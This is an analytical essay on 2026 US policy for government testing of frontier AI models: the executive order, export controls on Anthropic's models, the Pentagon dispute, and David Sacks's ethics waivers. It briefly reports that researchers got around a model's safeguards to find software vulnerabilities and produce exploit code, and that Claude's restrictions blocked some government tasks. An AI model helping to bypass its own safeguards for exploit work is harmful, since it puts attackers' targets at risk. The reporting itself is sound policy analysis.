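On 5 May the testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with announced agreements from two to five. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified environments. NIST added that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already gave NIST access to major new models before and after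 release. The basic arrangement was therefore the same under Biden and Trump.

Axios called the May agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The politics had changed more than the testing, since the centre had been evaluating models all along. The bigger change was that the White House was reportedly considering pre-clearance, under which a company would need the government's permission to release a new model. The reports came a day before the agreements were announced.

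### Ninety days, then thirty

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had an order ready by 21 May and had invited leading AI executives to the signing. The draft set up a voluntary scheme that gave the government 90 days to study a new model. The NSA would run classified evaluations, and the Treasury would help AI companies share information with people who defend critical infrastructure.

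Trump postponed the order a few hours before the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China.

He signed a revised version on 2 June, and accounts differ on how much had changed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* described the new version as significantly pared back. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. These accounts are compatible because the few words that changed included those that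 mattered most to companies.

David Sacks seems to have strongly influenced the result, although he had left his White House job in March. People familiar with the talks told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*) that he had secured the shorter period, voluntary terms, and a limit to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, who still worked at the White House, also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Others, whom Axios doesn't identify, had wanted mandatory testing. Some industry officials had asked for a limit of 14 days, so 30 days was a compromise.

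It is unclear how much of this Sacks achieved alone. Trump was not keen on the earlier draft either, and anonymous sources can exaggerate an ally's influence. But Sacks publicly confirmed joining the discussions and called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

The voluntary terms were probably already in the May draft. CyberScoop described that draft as voluntary, and BGR doesn't list the licensing clause among the notable changes. If Sacks won those points, he probably did so before the planned signing in May, or stopped someone from reopening them afterwards.

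The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than to the public. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, officials would have 60 days before general release. Under the order, however, the period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could take part and offer far less.

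Sacks wrote that the order was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version of an existing model. The order itself doesn't contain that limit. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, in consultation with other officials, so a director who disagreed with Sacks could include more.

### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He called the new order a rehash of earlier proposals, including Biden's 2023 order. The table compares the two orders' provisions for AI developers, using the text of Biden's order in the Federal Register (2023) and the White House text of the 2026 order.

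| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general powers; no particular statute named |
| Binding on developers | Yes | No |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Hacking ability above a threshold set through a classified benchmark |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and the results of their own tests | Access to the model, if they agree |
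| Who tests | The developer | The government |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication | Hacking |
| Time allowed | No waiting period; reports on an ongoing basis | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Not required | Benchmark classified; assessments shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Biden's order did not require companies to give the government their models for testing. The testing centre got access through separate, voluntary agreements. Trump's order goes further because it includes a request for the models themselves, which lets officials check companies' claims about them, but companies can refuse.

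The Biden and Trump orders also have different triggers. Biden's threshold was based on computing power, which a company can roughly estimate before training starts, so the government got early notice of large models. But computing power is a crude guide to danger, since a small model can be better at hacking than a larger one. Trump's threshold is based on the hacking ability that worries officials, which they can't measure without access to the model. If a developer doesn't submit its model for testing, the government may not learn that it is above the threshold until after release.

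Trump's order is also much narrower. It would not cover a model that was very good at helping someone make a biological weapon but poor at hacking. But the testing centre still evaluates models for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements.

The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that collecting sensitive details about powerful models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers. It also notes that the order provides no new money. The agencies have to build the benchmark and a new clearinghouse for software flaws out of their existing budgets.

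### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The June order was one of several ways the administration dealt with frontier developers in 2026, and some of the others were compulsory. The first began before Mythos, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes" but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

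The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under the first law and Trump's instruction to agencies on 26 March (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied on X that the designation under the second law was still "in full force and effect" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to decide the case quickly (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

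In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had broken the law and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for criticising the administration's views. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

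Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude information technology that poses a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

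The two courts disagree about the government's motive, and partly about what counts as a risk. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic had written its limits into its contract, which doesn't look much like sabotage or malice. But a commander whose software won't carry out an order in the middle of an operation has a real problem even if the supplier gave notice. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, though it is harder to say whether it also justifies a formal exclusion.

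Neither case is finished. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about military use of a model, not testing, but it affects how voluntary a testing scheme can be, because companies have seen how much refusing can hurt them. Warner warned that the administration might use testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had a similar worry, although he welcomed the June order's lack of compulsory licensing.

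### The export directive on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable's safeguards before the launch.

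Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, the same kind that had stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It explained that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

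That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government never published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, according to the company, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

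Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker very little that was not already available. Officials may still have been right to be alarmed on 12 June, when they had a report of a bypass in the most capable hacking model on the market and could not yet know how far it went. But the results suggest that a few days of testing would have been a better first response than an immediate licence requirement.

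The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that refuses more harmless requests from programmers but, by Anthropic's count, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The US testing centre tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

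Anthropic also promised more cooperation. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, send its own staff to help, and provide computing power for government research. The company described some of this as a continuation of work it had done for nearly two years. But it made these promises in the same announcement that reported the end of the controls, so the two are probably related.

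Trump's order did not prevent compulsory licensing. It says "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" such a scheme, which means only that officials can't use that section as their legal basis. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for a model already on the market. The same department had declined for a year to enforce Biden's rule on exporting the weights of advanced models.

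In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, was glad that the controls were gone but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

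### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

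OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, describing the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred approach for the long term. The US testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

The White House objected to an Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". An official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But Axios had also reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

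The official was legally right, because nothing in the June order required OpenAI to wait. But I doubt OpenAI felt entirely free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown it could take a competitor's best model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already been working with officials on the release when that happened. The 13-day delay was also short compared with the 90 days the May draft would have allowed.

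### The September accord and the position in December

The agencies had until 1 August to develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore negotiated in June without either, and could not look up which abilities would trigger a delay or how long it would last. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders still cannot check which models the NSA's director has designated.

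The accord of 29 September put more of the work on the companies and outside auditors. Auditors can check things that testing a finished model would miss, such as who inside the company can copy its weights. But an auditor hired by the company is less independent than a government tester, and the accord is only morally binding.

The accord also does not limit the government, so a company could honour it fully and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

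As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. The government's compulsory powers come from export and procurement laws that Congress wrote with other products in mind. The published rules are therefore all voluntary, and the government gave Anthropic little or no warning of the measures that forced it to act.

### Why testing came back

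The most common explanation is that new capabilities forced the administration to act. CIO Dive wrote that the debut of Mythos "upended the White House's calculus on AI", and the timing fits, with new agreements in May, an order in June and two interventions against particular models within weeks. The order's scope also fits, because it deals only with hacking, which is what Mythos was known for. If officials had simply adopted Biden's view of AI risk, they would probably have covered biological weapons too, as he did.

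Sacks's departure shortly before the policy changed is a weaker explanation. He had been the White House's leading sceptic, but he remained influential enough to help shorten the review period two months later, and even he accepted that a model like Mythos should go through some review.

Between 21 May and 2 June, however, the review period fell by two thirds because of Trump's worries about China and lobbying by Sacks and the industry. Mythos's hacking ability did not change in that time, so capabilities can't explain the form the policy took.

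The government could move so fast because staff and agreements had survived from the Biden years. The centre already had working agreements to build on, and it signed three new ones within about a month of the Mythos announcement. It also did the testing when the Commerce Department needed to know whether Fable's safeguards held and when the White House wanted more tests of GPT-5.6. The NSA and the Treasury had been given the leading roles in the new system, but it did not exist yet.

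Testing might have returned even without the centre, since the NSA has skilled hackers of its own and the UK institute was already testing some of the same models. But officials would then probably have depended more on what the companies told them during those weeks, or kept the restrictions in place for longer.

The White House began supporting pre-release testing again in 2026, after more than a year in which the centre had done the work with little encouragement from above. Government staff had never stopped testing before release. Some people would deny that this was a return, since the 2026 order is voluntary, covers one kind of risk and doesn't bring back the reports that Biden required. They are right about the reports, a difference Warner obscures by using the word "rehash", but the testing was voluntary under Biden too.

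## Conflict-of-interest rules and the case of David Sacks

David Sacks left his post as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser about two months before he helped shorten the government's review period for new models in June 2026. He was a technology investor throughout. Federal law lets an official keep such investments under certain conditions. Whether Sacks met them depends on what he owned, what he worked on and how many days he spent on it, and the White House has published only some of those facts.

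### How the rules work

The main rules are sections 202 and 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code. An ethics lawyer would work through them roughly in this order:

1. Is the person a regular employee, a special government employee or an informal adviser? Section 202 defines special government employees as people who perform "temporary duties" for "not to exceed one hundred and thirty days" in any 365. Section 208 applies to them and to regular employees alike. It does not apply to someone who merely phones the president with advice.
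2. Could the work affect the person's finances? Under section 208, officials commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count too. The effect on those interests has to be direct and predictable, not just possible.
3. Does the matter concern named parties or a general policy? An export licence for Nvidia has a named party. A rule for every cryptocurrency company does not, but section 208 still covers it because it affects one identifiable industry. Lawyers call this a "particular matter of general applicability". A policy for the whole economy, such as a change in income tax, is too broad to count.
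4. If there is a conflict, will the person sell the holding, stay out of the matter or get a waiver? The waiver has to come before the person takes part.

A wilful breach of section 208 can bring up to five years in prison, and any other breach up to one year.

In other respects, special government employees have looser rules than regular ones. For example, a private company can pay them for time they spend on government work. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could borrow scientists and other experts who would not give up their jobs. The looser rules made sense for people who would be in government only briefly.

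Section 208 provides for two main kinds of individual waiver:

| | Section 208(b)(1) | Section 208(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get one | Any official | Special government employees on federal advisory committees |
| Test | The interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work | The government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict |
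| Who signs | The official responsible for the appointment | The official responsible for the appointment |

The advisory committee test is easier for a wealthy investor to pass, because the government can grant a waiver even for a very large stake if it needs the person enough.

The Office of Government Ethics, a small independent agency, writes the detailed rules and advises on waivers. Agencies are supposed to consult it, but they can grant a waiver without its agreement. In February 2025 Trump fired the office's Senate-confirmed director. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that no president had done this before. By May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative.

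### A part-time job at his own request

Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that Sacks would guide the administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) explained in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that a special government employee did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but had to stay out of matters that could affect them.

Trump's team scaled back the role because Sacks did not want to leave his firm or go through the confirmation process that a full-time post would have required, according to press reports that Warren cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks wrote on X that he had wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. He took no government salary.

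The firm is Craft Ventures, which Sacks started in 2017 and has invested in hundreds of start-ups. Because he remained a general partner, section 208 treated Craft's investments as his own, including the parts that belonged to other people, so selling only his personal holdings would not have removed the conflict.

Staying out of the decisions was not realistic either, because an adviser on AI and cryptocurrency who avoided every matter affecting companies in those fields would have had almost nothing to do. The remaining options were to sell assets and to obtain waivers, and Sacks did both.

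### What he sold and what he kept

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after Trump chose him, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks himself. He also began selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds.

The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, applied to Sacks's remaining interests. David Warrington, the White House counsel, granted it for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording covered work on rules and legislation for the whole industry, but not decisions about a single company that Craft partly owned.

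Warrington's reasoning was based on the size of Sacks's holdings relative to his wealth. According to Warren's letter, Sacks still owned stakes in private cryptocurrency companies through Craft, which he could not easily sell, but they made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House accepted that Sacks's work could affect the value of these stakes but considered them too small to influence him.

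The second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted it online on 13 June, and that Sacks appeared to be selling his interests in companies that build large AI models or run huge data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his stake in Amazon.

Accounts differ on when the White House granted the AI waiver. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June, while *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) dates both waivers to March. The White House may have signed the AI waiver in March and published it in June.

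The date matters legally because Sacks was already working on AI policy in the spring, including a deal in May to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates. Without a waiver, he had to stay out of any particular matter that directly affected something he or Craft still owned. A White House spokeswoman said he had stayed out of such matters until he sold the conflicting assets or received a waiver. His own spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal.

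### How 99% and 449 can both be true

The White House wrote that Sacks had sold, or started to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that could raise a conflict of interest. The New York Times examined his filings and found that he and Craft had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) also reports more than 400 AI-related investments.

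Someone who read only one of these figures would get a completely wrong idea of the other, but they are compatible. They describe different groups of companies. The White House's percentage refers only to investments that officials had judged to be potential conflicts. The 449 companies are those that the newspaper's reporters linked to AI, and the waiver put very few of them in that category:

11 listed as AI interests + 438 listed as software or hardware = 449

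So the disagreement is mostly about the 438. The waiver listed Palantir, for instance, as "software as a service", although the company advertises its products as AI. Forty-one of the 449 had AI in their names. The White House's explanation was that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that many of them probably would in future.

That was a reasonable way to separate a company that trains AI models from one that sells payroll software with a chatbot, but it worked less well over time. By late 2025, nearly any software company could expect to gain from the cheap AI and light regulation that Sacks was promoting, so a classification that was accurate in the spring could be out of date before he left.

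The two figures also seem to use different measures, since the newspaper counted investments and the White House percentage probably refers to their value. If the percentage were also a count, and the 11 AI interests were the last 1% of Sacks's conflicting holdings, he would have started with about 1,100 such holdings, which seems too many. If it refers to value, selling a few large stakes in companies such as Amazon and Meta could get him to 99% while hundreds of small ones remained.

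Outsiders cannot check this because Sacks's filings do not give the value of the holdings he kept or the dates he sold the rest. The White House's figure also includes sales that had only begun.

### Counting the days

Working half-time would have put Sacks right at the limit for a special government employee. A year has about 260 weekdays:

260 ÷ 2 = 130

Without the 11 federal holidays, half a year's work comes to about 125 days, so he had perhaps a week to spare.

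If Sacks had worked every weekday from Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, he would have used up the 130 days by 18 July. Eight members of Congress, led by Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, wrote to him on 17 September to ask how many days he had worked. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), gave the date as 25 July because it left out five federal holidays.

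That letter is a request for information, and it contains no evidence that he went over. By the lawmakers' own count there had been 167 business days by then. At half-time he would have worked about 84 of them:

167 ÷ 2 ≈ 84

To pass 130, he would have needed to work on 78% of them, or nearly four days a week.

Under the ethics office's guidance, a day counts toward the limit if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial work. The White House said that it counted only the days on which Sacks worked as AI and crypto czar. Craft said that he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. But if Sacks spent an hour in California on the phone about an executive order, that would use up a day, even if he spent the other seven hours on Craft's business. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while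 he was away from Washington.

They asked for a list of the days he had worked, to be provided by 1 October. The eight were seven Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, so they were in the minority in both chambers and could not force him to answer. No day-by-day record appears to have become public.

Whether someone qualifies as a special government employee depends at first on how many days the agency expects them to work, and going over 130 days is not in itself a crime. Under guidance the ethics office issued in 2000, someone appointed on a good-faith estimate keeps that status for the rest of the 365 days, even if the work takes longer than expected. The agency then has to make a new estimate for the next period. For Sacks, that would have been in January 2026.

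If the White House had never really expected Sacks to stay under the limit, he would have been a regular employee all along, so the lawmakers cited a report that a White House colleague had said he had "no intention of leaving". Section 208 would have applied to him in the same way, but as a regular employee he would have faced tighter limits on outside work and on representing others before the government.

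The lawmakers went further and wrote that Craft could pay Sacks only because he was a special government employee, which may be too strong. They cited section 209, which bars outside pay for government work, but the section also exempts officials who serve without a government salary, as Sacks did. Separate rules restrict what senior full-time officials can earn elsewhere, so the lawmakers could still be right that Craft could not otherwise have paid him.

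An overrun would also have weakened the case for the waivers. The White House noted in the first waiver that the rules for special government employees assume they will serve "on a temporary basis".

### Were the waivers sound?

Waivers are common, but Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, thought Sacks's were highly unusual because they covered so much. She called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

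Clark's legal argument is more specific than these phrases suggest. The cryptocurrency waiver gave the size of Sacks's remaining stakes as a percentage of his assets, without a dollar figure. That might be enough for a law professor, she told Loizos, but 3.8% of Sacks's assets was "a heck of a lot of money". Forbes considers him a billionaire. For someone with exactly $1 billion, the stakes could be worth as much as $38 million:

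$1 billion × 3.8% = $38 million

Judging by the percentage rather than the amount makes some sense, because the test is whether an interest would influence this particular person, and $38 million matters less to a billionaire than to almost anyone else. But it also means, oddly, that the richer officials are, the more they can keep in the industry they oversee.

Clark also argued that the White House had ignored how much the stakes could grow, although the regulations require officials to consider "potential profit or loss". This seems to be her best point, because venture capital firms expect many of their investments to fail and a few to return many times what they cost. The current value of a stake in a young company is therefore a poor guide to what its owner hopes to make from it.

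Her prediction that "no one will be able to prosecute him" is probably right for anything the waivers covered. But such a waiver requires the official to have fully disclosed the interest beforehand, and it does not protect work outside its terms. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring a case, long enough for a different administration to take office.

Hoffman defended Sacks by saying that the ethics office had decided which types of AI investment he had to sell, and that he followed the rules for special government employees. Sacks went further on his podcast, *All-In*, saying that the office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments.

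The White House wrote in the cryptocurrency waiver that it had consulted the ethics office but that the final decision was its own, so "approved" overstates the office's role. In May 2025 Warren asked the office what it had recommended and whether it was consulted before or after Trump fired its director. A more independent director could not have blocked the waiver, but might have been more willing to object in public.

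The other defence is that the job cost Sacks money. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments "at a substantial cost" to his wealth. This is plausible, because owners of fast-growing AI companies did very well in 2025 and Sacks had to give up his stake in xAI, among others. Regular officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot. A person close to Sacks also told Loizos that Craft had to check every AI and cryptocurrency deal with White House ethics staff, which would have slowed the firm down.

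Sacks may still have had something to gain from the assets he kept, even if he lost money on those he sold. Determining whether he gained overall would require a full account of both.

Warren and Stansbury proposed a bill that would have required the ethics office's agreement before the White House could issue Sacks's waivers, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). He would also have had to publish his financial disclosure and stay out of more decisions that affected his investments. The bill addresses the two main weaknesses in his case, which were that the White House was judging its own adviser and that outsiders could not check its figures.

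### A breach, a lawful conflict or personal gain?

Officials can break the rules, have a conflict of interest that the rules allow, or profit from their decisions, and each of these can happen without the others. *Special Interests over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on Elon Musk, another special government employee, acknowledged, "Not every action listed below represents a violation of federal law". The same caution applies to Sacks.

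The public record does not show that Sacks broke the law, and no court or ethics body is known to have found a breach. The main open questions are how many days he worked, the date of the AI waiver, and whether he took part in any decision about a named company in which he or Craft had a stake. The White House could probably answer all of them by publishing its records.

Sacks had a conflict of interest, which the White House had waived. Section 208(b)(1) waivers exist only for people with a conflicting interest, and the White House wrote in his first waiver that he could affect the value of his own investments. Hoffman called the conflict-of-interest story "false", and she may be right if she meant that he had broken no rules.

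There is much less evidence that Sacks gained personally. The New York Times concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit", which is a claim about potential gains, not money he had made.

The closest case involves BitGo, a cryptocurrency company. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law regulating stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant value, usually a dollar). After Congress passed it in July 2025, BitGo advertised its services to stablecoin issuers as a perfect fit for the new rules. In September the company filed to go public. Craft owned 7.8% of it, worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Craft sold its stake in 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

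Hoffman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. It applied to the whole industry, so it was the kind of general matter the first waiver allowed Sacks to work on. To prove that Sacks gained from the law, someone would need to know what Craft received for its stake, how much of that went to him, and what BitGo would have been worth without the law. Craft could disclose the first two, but the third would always be an estimate.

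The timing of his cryptocurrency sales raises a similar problem. Prices jumped in early March 2025 when Trump announced a national cryptocurrency reserve, then fell back. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren asked Sacks when he and Craft had sold their holdings. Sacks said he had sold his cryptocurrency before joining the White House, in which case he would have missed the profit from the jump. According to the waiver, three other holdings in the industry were still being sold on 5 March.

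The date of an investment announcement can also mislead. In July 2025 Vultron, a start-up that helps companies win federal contracts, announced $22 million in funding and mentioned that a White House adviser, Sacks, had co-founded one of its investors. This looked like a serious conflict of interest, but Vultron's chief executive said the company had secured the money before Sacks joined the administration.

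*All-In* might have brought Sacks money more directly. Ticket sales for the podcast's yearly conference rose from about $15 million in 2024 to $21 million in 2025, and Hoffman said Sacks could share in them, though he had given up the show's revenue related to AI and cryptocurrency. The podcast was already popular, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from his job. Sacks had also planned for *All-In* to host the July 2025 event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan, and the show asked potential sponsors for $1 million each. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host. Hoffman said the show lost money on the event.

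Some of Sacks's opponents think that his finances are a distraction. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was "his judgment". Conflict-of-interest rules can't address an adviser's judgment. An adviser with no investments could sincerely believe that AI companies need less regulation, and wouldn't need a waiver.

### After March 2026

In late March 2026 Sacks disclosed that he had left the post, The Verge reported in *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*. According to AI Directory, his time as a special government employee ended after he reached the 130-day limit. If he had worked 130 days in total since the inauguration, he averaged about two days a week for 14 months, which fits what Craft had said about his schedule. But the limit applies to any 365-day period, so he could lawfully have worked more than 130 days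 in those 14 months.

Sacks kept a public role. On 25 March, Trump appointed the first members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Trump had planned this role for Sacks since at least December 2024, when he said Sacks would lead the council.

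MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) identified him as co-chair on 2 June, and the Revolving Door Project did the same in July. The council still had its own page on the White House website in late October. Sacks is therefore probably still co-chair in December 2026, although the latest clear confirmation is from July.

His legal status on the council is unclear. People who join a federal advisory committee for their own expertise normally serve as special government employees. If Sacks does, section 208 covers his council work, his days on the council count towards a new total, and he could get the easier kind of waiver. If the White House instead treats him as a representative of the industry, section 208 does not apply. The announcement of 25 March did not mention the members' ethics status, and Sacks has said he is no longer a special government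 employee.

Even if section 208 applies, it might not restrict the council much. A recommendation that the United States invest more in AI research is too broad to be a particular matter, so a co-chair could work on it whatever he owned.

The rules for former officials are also narrow. Section 207 permanently bars them from representing someone else before the government in a case with named parties if they worked on that case personally and substantially. Senior officials cannot lobby their old department for a year after leaving. This one-year ban covers special government employees only if they worked at least 60 days in their final year of service. It may not apply to an unpaid adviser, because the law defines most senior officials by their salary.

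These rules do not stop a former official from telling the president what he thinks of a draft executive order, as long as he is speaking for himself. Sacks could therefore take part in the discussions about the June order without a waiver, even if he had kept all his investments. If he took part purely as a private citizen, he did not have to disclose those investments either.

Presidents can also set stricter rules by executive order. Biden required his appointees to sign an ethics pledge with longer lobbying restrictions, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The pledge covered only full-time appointees, so it probably would not have bound Sacks anyway.

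Journalists have described Sacks's role inconsistently. In June 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) identified him as a former official, but in September the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

Sacks's firm, Craft, has moved closer to politics. Two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns for less regulation of AI, are senior executives at Craft, according to a Utah company filing cited in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). The third appears to be a fundraiser close to Vice President Vance. Section 208 does not apply to their work as directors, because running a political group is not government work.

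## Other ties to industry and whether they change policy

Sacks's investments are the best-known tie between an official and the AI industry, but there are other kinds. Officials may also have come from an AI company, hope to join one, depend on an outside funder for their salary, or have relatives who do business with the industry. Federal law regulates some of these ties strictly and others barely at all.

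### Six ties and the rules for them

| Tie | Possible incentive | Main rule for federal officials |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | A decision can raise their value | Section 208: sell, stay out or get a waiver |
| Past employer | Loyalty, friendships and shared assumptions | For a year, stay out of cases involving the employer unless the agency gives permission |
| Hoped-for future employer | Leniency now may help with a job later | Section 208, but only once job talks begin |
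| Outside funding of staff | Pleasing the funder, who may also pick people who already agree | Section 208 covers the employer's interests but not those of a donor behind it |
| Seat on an advisory council | Advice can help the member's own company | Section 208 with broad exemptions, or nothing if the member represents an industry |
| Donations and family business | Gratitude, or hope of more | Bribery law, if prosecutors can prove an exchange |

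The rule on past employers applies only to matters with named parties, so someone who had just left an AI company could help write a policy for all developers. Section 208 does not apply to Congress, the president or the vice president. It also does not cover the interests of an official's adult children.

### Staff with outside funding

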